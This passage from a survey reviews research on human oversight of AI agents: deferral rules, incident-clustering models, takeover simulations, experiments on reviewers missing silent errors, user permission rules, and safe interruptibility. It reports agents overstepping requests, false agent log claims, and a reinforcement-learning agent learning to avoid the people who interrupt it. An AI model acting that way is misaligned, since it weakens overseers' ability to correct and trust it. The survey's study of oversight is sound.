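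The best place for a checkpoint depends partly on how often the agent reaches it. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates oversight cost by multiplying the extra cost of a human decision by the expected number of visits to each checkpoint, then adding a penalty for errors in the decisions the agent makes alone. A checkpoint that the agent reaches 30 times in a job therefore costs 30 times as much as one it reaches once. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) divides a long job into stages and looks for the set of reviews that minimises misalignment plus oversight cost. Feedback at one stage can guide all the stages after it, which is a reason to consider an early review.

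### Losses that an average hides

Average cost is a reasonable guide when a company takes the same kind of action thousands of times and can absorb each loss, but a poor one when a single loss would be irreversible. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of an error that would destroy the company. Without review, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors reduces it to 33%. Depending on the cost of delay, either policy could be cheaper on average, but owners who want the company to survive should accept neither. They need to set a maximum chance of disaster and stay below it, perhaps by forbidding the action or redesigning the system so that people can undo it.

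Rare, very large losses also make the average hard to estimate. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $190.1 million. The average is still $2 million, but a company that has recorded 50 errors has about a 60% chance of never having seen the large loss. A company that hadn't seen it would estimate the loss per error at $100,000, calculate that review prevents only $600 of losses per action, and drop the review. If losses have no upper bound, they may have no finite average.

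Assigning an enormous penalty to the worst case doesn't solve the problem, because that penalty then determines the answer. In a calculation that left out fatigue, Turan penalized letting a catastrophic action through 50 times as heavily as a needless query. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost every action to a person, which is more than the simulation's reviewer, who tires, could handle.

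### Learning to defer

An average error rate can also hide large differences between actions. Suppose the agent is wrong in 8.2% of one tenth of its actions and in 0.2% of the rest, for an average of 1%. If the company reviews only the risky tenth, it gains about $9,290 per action taken, compared with $6,455 if it reviews everything. But to review selectively, the company needs a way to tell which actions are risky.

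In an older approach called rejection learning, a system passes a case to a person when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. If passing a case on is counted as 5% as bad as an error, the system decides only when it is at least 95% confident. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this rule ignores how well the person would do. In their example, a program is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

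Their alternative, learning to defer, trains a system to reduce total error, counting the system's errors when it decides and the person's when it defers. The system therefore applies the review rule case by case, using the person's expected performance in each case instead of a fixed penalty for asking.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal defendants and patients, using simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. One simulated decision-maker had extra information but was unreliable on one group of people, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The deferring system learned to send this decision-maker more cases from the group on which it was reliable, and the best combinations were more accurate than the model or the decision-maker alone. So an agent that outperforms its supervisor on average may still benefit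 from asking for help with some cases.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for when all errors are equally bad. The system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right about that case. A company can also add a penalty for asking the person, which makes deferral rarer. The paper provides a training method that would find the best rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several later training objectives can miss a perfect division of work even when the models being trained could represent one.

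The cost of asking a person strongly affects whether review is worthwhile. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the system sorted small photographs and could defer to a simulated person whose answers came from real annotators' records. Their method got 96.3% of the images right, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimated the system's and the person's confidence separately. But it deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%, or about 23 extra deferrals for each error avoided. At $50 per deferral, avoiding an error would cost about $1,150, which is worth paying if an error costs $2 million but not if it costs $100.

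Higher accuracy can also hide who bears the errors. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when the confidence method combined them. A utility that combines an agent with a fair-minded engineer should therefore check how the combination treats different districts, as well as checking each one separately.

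Learning to defer needs many past cases that have both a person's answer and a verified correct one. A grid operator may have enough such cases for routine faults but will have few for major blackouts. The records can also go out of date, since engineers who have lost practice will do worse on deferred cases than the system predicts.

Language models can also judge when to refer a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for this. If the person will decide correctly, the agent should act alone when its chance of being right is at least 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. In the worked example above, which also includes delay and imperfect review, the equivalent threshold is about 99.5%.

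They tested eight language models, all weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The accuracy at which a model escalated half its decisions ranged from about 53% to more than 91%, and neither model size nor architecture predicted it. Each model's average estimate of its own accuracy fell between 76% and 97%, but their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. After further training, one model made the right choice almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. The training seems to have taught the model to apply the threshold but not to judge its own reliability. An agent that misjudges its accuracy by even one percentage point can't reliably apply a 99.5% threshold.

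A buyer cannot infer from accuracy alone how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### When one incident leads to another

Learning to defer treats each case separately, but an agent on a long task works with the results of its own earlier actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how this affects when to review. If errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, the best policy can be to review only some actions, even when the harm from any one is less than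 the cost of reviewing it. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and has no estimates from real agents.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study the same problem over time. They ask when a person should take over from an agent, how much checking to do, and when to hand control back. They describe the agent's mistakes with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. Written as a sum over past incidents, the formula is:

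λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t, e) + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate at which incidents of type i occur at time t, and μᵢ is the baseline rate without earlier incidents. The sums cover every earlier incident, where j is its type and s is when it happened. The function φᵢⱼ is how much that incident still raises the current rate, and e is the effort put into checking.

Yan and colleagues distinguish state incidents, in which the agent gets a fact about its project or environment wrong, from action incidents, in which it attempts something invalid. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file using the wrong path, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. An incident of either type can raise the rate of both types.

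In their simulator, for example, state incidents have a baseline rate of 0.35 per unit of time, and a run lasts eight units. If nobody is checking, the rate jumps to 0.75 immediately after one such incident, then falls to about 0.43 one unit later if no other incident occurs. Checking at half the maximum effort halves the initial jump. The state incident also raises the rate of action incidents from 0.25 to 0.35.

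The simulated project can run in two modes. In the human mode, a person chooses the work and how carefully to check it, and still gets help from AI. In the autonomous mode, a fixed AI policy chooses the work with only a minimal automatic safeguard. The human mode costs more to run, and each change of mode adds a fee. The fee discourages the supervisor from taking over after every small mistake and handing control back minutes later. The supervisor controls only how likely a handover is in the next short interval, not exactly when it happens.

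Catching one mistake may prevent several others, a benefit that the simple rule misses. A person also has reason to keep checking for a while after the visible damage is repaired, because the raised risk of further mistakes takes time to fade.

### Evidence from agents' records

Before simulating handovers, Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones. They first used AgentLogs, a collection of records from coding agents on the software platform GitHub. They took 163 sessions from five projects, fitted their models on 85 and held out the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. They compared the Hawkes model with a baseline that used the same information about the project, the AI model and the time elapsed, but no incident history.

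The second test used ODCV-Bench, which gives agents tasks with conflicting objectives and constraints. The analysis covered 950 runs with 9,017 scored decisions, including 270 failures. These records lack reliable times, so the models predicted whether each successive decision would fail.

| Test | Gain from incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of incidents | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
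| AgentLogs, timing and type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, failures | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicted what happened. Spread over the 52 incidents, the 10-nat gain raises the likelihood by about 21% per incident. All three intervals exclude zero, so incident history improved the predictions.

The AgentLogs evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. Only eight of the held-out sessions had more than one incident, and the history model did slightly worse than the baseline on one of the five projects. In an earlier split with 26 test sessions, the 95% intervals included zero. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, partly because they had examined the data before choosing the larger test set. In ODCV-Bench, the failures they counted were mostly technical, such as a command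 without a required argument, so the result doesn't show that violations of safety constraints cluster in the same way.

Earlier mistakes can help predict later ones without causing them, because a difficult task can produce several mistakes independently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates repeated exposure, where an agent has more opportunities to fail, from contamination, where it keeps and reuses a faulty result. Correcting the first error would prevent later ones if it had contaminated the agent's work, but might do little if the task is simply hard. In either case, several recent incidents could be a good reason for a person to look more closely.

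### Simulated takeovers

Yan and colleagues then trained a supervisor policy by trial and error in their simulator, giving it a gradually fading record of incidents. They scored it on project quality minus operating costs, handover costs and a penalty for instability. All the scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. They ran each policy 4,096 times from each starting mode for which it was defined.

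When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control. A policy trained in the same way without the fading record scored −95.0 when the AI started and −97.2 when the person started, and the second score is worse than keeping the person in control throughout. The fading record did not improve two other training methods. The comparison used one trained version of each policy, so its intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

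They also changed the simulator's settings and trained a new policy for each. The table shows how long the person was in control and how many incidents occurred.

| Change in settings | Human control, AI starts | Human control, person starts | Incidents, AI starts | Incidents, person starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 58.4% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Spread of incidents × 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
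| Spread of incidents × 1.5 | 73.6% | 98.1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Fixed cost of human mode × 0.75 | 76.0% | 99.6% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Fixed cost of human mode × 1.25 | 13.7% | 19.1% | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Handover fee × 2 | 43.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

When incidents spread more strongly, the person was in control for longer and fewer incidents occurred. When human control became more expensive, the policy allowed more incidents to save money. This tradeoff followed from the weights in its objective, which a board that cared more about safety would have to change. The results are also very sensitive to cost. When the AI started in control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard setting to 25% above it cut human control from 76% of the time to 14%. A company would therefore need fairly accurate cost figures before relying on such a policy.

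Doubling the penalty for a handover made whoever started in control more likely to keep it. The choice of who starts therefore matters more when a handover takes more time or effort, as it may in a control room where the engineer first has to work out what the agent has been doing.

The simulation assumes that checking weakens the spread of incidents, so its results aren't evidence of that effect. If checking had little effect on later incidents, the human mode would lose much of its advantage. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback from people improved agents' code repairs, but the gains depended on the quality of the feedback. The simulated person also never tires, unlike the reviewer in Turan's model.

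A second assumption is that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. In AgentLogs, the researchers identified incidents afterwards, sometimes with evidence that wasn't available at the time. A real supervisor may learn of a false claim only after the agent has relied on it for an hour. Yan and colleagues expect incidents to accumulate during such delays, before anyone takes over, which could make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning.

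The model also assumes that checking doesn't change how much damage each incident does, and its mathematical guarantees don't cover losses that have no finite average. The autonomous AI policy is frozen, so the results don't cover an agent that learns in operation. The simulation has no emergency stop, and even at the highest takeover rate, the average wait for a handover is a quarter of a time unit, about 3% of the run. A company that can't tolerate that wait needs an automatic limit that engineers have set and tested beforehand.

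## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Whether review is worth its delay depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches, and the most direct way to find out is to run experiments on people. Many of these experiments test an argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator no longer does the everyday work that kept their skills fresh, and spends much of the day on tiring monitoring. When something goes wrong, they have to handle the hardest cases while out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need to train operators.

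This problem gets worse as the automation improves. If an agent on a power grid handles 999 of every 1,000 overloaded lines, the engineer practises only on the one that the agent couldn't handle.

### Regaining control after a failure

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a human specialist's decisions, until the system failed. Those with poorer situation awareness, a weaker grasp of what was happening and what it meant, took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris point to a shift from working things out to passively receiving answers. Years of lost practice can't explain a result from a single laboratory experiment, so even an engineer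 with fresh skills may struggle to take over.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage of the task, or if it also took over later stages such as deciding and acting. The table shows how four measures correlated with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean the measure always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

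| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Their method ranks conditions by whether they differed significantly, not by how much, so the correlations don't show how much performance a designer would gain or lose. The result for workload falls just short of statistical significance, and the experiments on awareness had conflicting results. Four found no effect, and two found better awareness with more automation. One of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999),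 put 30 people through a simulated control task with several failures.

Whether the automation chooses the action seems to matter most. In six of the experiments, the less automated version only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated one also selected what to do. In these six, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues think that choosing an action oneself builds the understanding needed to take over later. An engineer who learns that a line will overload in ten minutes still has to study the rest of the grid to decide how to reroute the power. If the agent decides, the engineer may never find out which other lines have spare capacity, and will need that information if the agent fails.

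However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and the researchers made this comparison after looking for patterns in the data. The explanation is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, so it is a reasonable argument for letting engineers keep choosing some actions themselves, but it doesn't establish how many actions a grid company should leave to them.

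### Advice, explanations and the final say

People can also supervise badly while the automation is still running. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, despite contrary evidence. An engineer makes an error of omission by ignoring a rising temperature because the agent raised no alarm, and an error of commission by opening a switch on the agent's advice when the gauges show it should stay closed.

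The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, also makes supervision less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people used the same interface, with an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

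Their meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 shows the same pattern. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

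In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision, as a human in the loop does. The results therefore suggest that adding human approval is a poor way to improve average accuracy when the agent outperforms its supervisor. They don't show whether approval is still worthwhile for preventing rare disasters, because the meta-analysis doesn't weight errors by the harm they would cause.

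In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which agrees with the case for dividing a task by stages. But the division of labour was not assigned at random, so other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

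Explaining the AI's advice to help people judge it made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people who received explanations improved more over working alone than people who didn't. This doesn't necessarily mean that they caught more errors, because someone who follows a strong AI more often will usually beat their own unaided score even if they also follow its mistakes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that explanations can increase over-reliance when they are hard to process or merely make the advice sound more plausible.

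### Silent errors in an agent's work

People who supervise a language-model agent have to judge its finished work, such as a program or a booking, and the steps that led to it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks and a coding agent to do them with. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

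Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Asking participants how confident they were would therefore have been a poor way to find the bad reviews.

Carelessness explains only a few of these failures. The table shows how far participants got.

| Step | Cases, out of 71 |
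|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and wrongly ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Participants had to think of that test and then understand the result, and in five cases they misread output that showed the error.

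An employer who counts clicks or tests would have rated most of these people as diligent. Typing was a slightly misleading sign. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes on average instead of 5.8, though they may have spent some of the extra time repairing what they had found. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that some people who relied heavily on a model hesitated and asked it follow-up questions but still adopted its answer.

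Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, a company choosing an overseer should care more about whether the person could do the work than about whether they have used agents before.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, it would be a serious problem for people supervising a reliable agent, because they see long runs of correct work between failures.

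### Better displays and earlier intervention

Supervisors might do better with a clearer view of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, explored this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, people and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

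The researchers then compared several ways of summarising a finished task. People made the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. An explanation can mislead people in this way because a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly.

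For the last study, the team built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With only 12 people, these estimates are imprecise, and a larger study might find a useful gain in accuracy. A company that chose a display by asking users how confident they felt could still easily buy one that does little for accuracy.

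Supervisors could also intervene when the agent has made a plan but not yet acted. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people on everyday tasks such as payments and travel bookings. The agent was built on GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct the agent as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

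Participants trusted good and bad plans almost equally. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each of the three flawed plans, and between 81% and 97% trusted each of the three sound ones. Editing lowered the sound plans' average scores from a perfect five to between 4.3 and 4.8. But it improved a plan that had combined two actions into one step, which had caused the agent to skip a payment.

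Correcting the agent as it worked helped most in a travel task where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary. The share of correct results rose from about 5% to about 22%, so most people still did not correct the mistake. Neither kind of involvement improved results consistently across tasks, and doing both made the work more demanding. A current agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but the experiment does not suggest that people would be better at recognising those that remain.

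### Who approves what an agent wasn't asked to do

Ting Yan (2026; not the Yan of the takeover simulations), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied whether an assistant had permission to act, rather than whether its actions were correct. In the experiment, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

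| | Approve every action | AI model screens actions | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about one | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. They manually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions that they covered.

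The 67% approval rate is partly a selection effect, since people who chose "never" for a category were not asked about it and so couldn't refuse. That doesn't explain why the group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported high control.

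Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless even if nobody asked for it. Without that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, and the groups stay in the same order. The comparison also warrants caution because Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and that group's difference from the AI-screened group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

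These results complicate the case for setting limits in advance. A firm limit can work well, but people who don't want to commit to one will write a rule that sends the decision back to themselves. The experiment also gives no evidence that fewer requests make people more careful, because the group with the most requests approved the smallest share of unrequested actions. But a session with 18 requests is too short to test fatigue, and habits may change in more than one way over longer periods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that, in real use, experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more.

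### The claim that oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a claim or consider another view. Newcomers may never learn the job well enough to supervise it, and experts may rely too much on an agent for tasks slightly outside their field.

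Mitchell and colleagues also describe how supervisors' fatigue could affect the agents. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, such as approval. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, which makes the next supervisor less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

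Bainbridge's problem and the experiments above support part of Mitchell and colleagues' case, that people supervise agents badly and don't notice. The claim that supervising makes people worse over time needs different evidence, because a study that lasts an hour or two can't show a decline over years. Where these studies do track change, they don't show a decline. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skills, along with early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors. Evidence from people's working lives bears more directly on skill loss.

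Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The improvement between rounds suggests that people can adapt if somebody shows them what they missed. At work, silent errors may go undiscovered, so supervisors get much less of this feedback.

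Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but reply that an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and skill to assess it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their better display saved time but did little to improve people's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that well-aligned agents won't need oversight, because they think perfect agents are unrealistic, partly because users have conflicting needs.

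### Remedies and their tests

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, most of them from earlier research. Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's, or asking them what assumption their approval rests on. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Regular practice without AI maintains the skills supervisors need to judge the agent's work. Employers can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, schedule breaks, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving.

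Two new proposals are to track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and to check whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

Deliberate friction has the best experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people received AI advice. Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance where explanations had not. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested friction on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Drawing attention to the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance more than the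 other designs did, without making the work feel more demanding. This is promising for agents, which often show a plan before they act, though a flawed plan for an essay does less harm than a flawed plan for a waterworks. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and extra checking delays the action.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a trial of scientific peer review in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. Short training packages improved this only modestly. Low catch rates therefore occur when experts check other people's work as well as when people supervise AI, and a brief course is unlikely to fix them.

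| Remedy | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing people to think about AI advice | 199 | Less over-reliance |
| Questioning a plan's assumptions | 214 | Less over-reliance, no added mental load |
| Display of requirements and assumptions | 12 | Faster checking, little change in accuracy |
| Standing rules that users write | 113 | Fewer requests than approving everything, but less protection |
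| Showing people their results | 36 | More defects fixed, but no group without feedback for comparison |
| Short training for peer reviewers | 522 | Modest improvement |

Rotation and practice without AI have much less support as remedies for people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work in favour of both but test neither. Rotation has a precedent in adaptive automation, which returns control to the person at intervals to keep their monitoring sharp. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* studied such schedules in a control task, a much narrower setting than a job in which someone runs the grid by hand one week and supervises an agent the next. Practice without AI follows directly from Bainbridge's argument and is probably worthwhile, but these experiments don't show how many hours an engineer would need.

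Planted errors already work as a measurement, since Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects were planted errors. It is less certain that planting errors keeps reviewers alert. If one correct task is enough to make people relax, an employer would have to plant errors very often, and each one takes time that reviewers could spend on real work.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Laboratory experiments can compare two displays or two approval rules under the same conditions, and random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference in results to the design. They are much less suited to estimating how many errors a trained operator will catch on the job, because the errors that matter most are rare. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous error in 10,000 actions and an operator reviews 100 actions a day. The operator would see an error about once every 100 working days and would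 need about 20 years to see 50.

Researchers therefore make failures common in these experiments. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested. People who have just seen several failures have reason to stay alert, so these experiments may overstate how well people would supervise after months without a failure. In real incidents, people often notice problems late. None of the public reports of coding-agent incidents in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes anyone noticing the problem before the action began.

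Other differences, however, could make people supervise automation better at work than in experiments. Most participants have little at stake, and one in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more carefully if the task had mattered. Trained operators also know their system, follow procedures and work in teams. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, 14 of which used students. Three of the other four used experts in realistic simulations. Expertise didn't noticeably change the pattern, but three experiments are too few to be sure that it doesn't.

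Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators at work, doubt that findings about levels of automation in simple tasks apply to complex systems at all. They argue that complex systems are different in kind, because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts and is essentially unpredictable. They would prefer to study complex settings directly and base design principles on what happens there. Their argument is a good reason not to apply a correlation of −0.34 or a catch rate of 39% to a nuclear plant, but less of a reason to dismiss the mechanisms behind those figures. An operator who hasn't been following events has to catch up in a complex plant too, and has more to catch up on.

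A grid company could estimate how well its own engineers would catch faults by having them supervise its agent in a training simulator, using different displays and rules, with planted faults that the alarms don't reveal. People in a simulator usually expect trouble, so the engineers would probably catch a larger share of the faults than they would on an ordinary night shift. If even that share were too low to justify the delay that review causes, the company would have good reason to redesign the review before relying on it.

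## Tests of learning agents on grids, plants and other control systems

When an engineer stops an ordinary controller, only the current action changes, but stopping an agent that is still learning can also change how it acts later. Overseeing such an agent therefore depends partly on what it learns from correction and on how long its test results still predict its behavior.

Many control agents use reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, observes the result and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to collect more total reward. On a grid, the reward might rise with every hour without a blackout and fall with the cost of the power. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it can find methods that engineers hadn't thought of. It can also learn to avoid anything that regularly reduces its reward, including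 a person who keeps stopping it.

### When an interruption becomes training data

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the example of a warehouse robot to show how human interruptions can change what an agent learns. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owners. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners only wanted to keep it dry.

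Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it still learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on how it estimates the value of an action. They compare two standard learning rules:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but this example ignores it. Suppose a grid agent loads a line heavily. Its best next action is worth 10, but half the time an engineer forces a safer action worth 2. Q-learning values the position at 10 because it counts only the best next action. Sarsa values it at 6, the average of the actions taken. If another route is worth 7, the Sarsa agent will switch to it and the Q-learning agent won't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning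 is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

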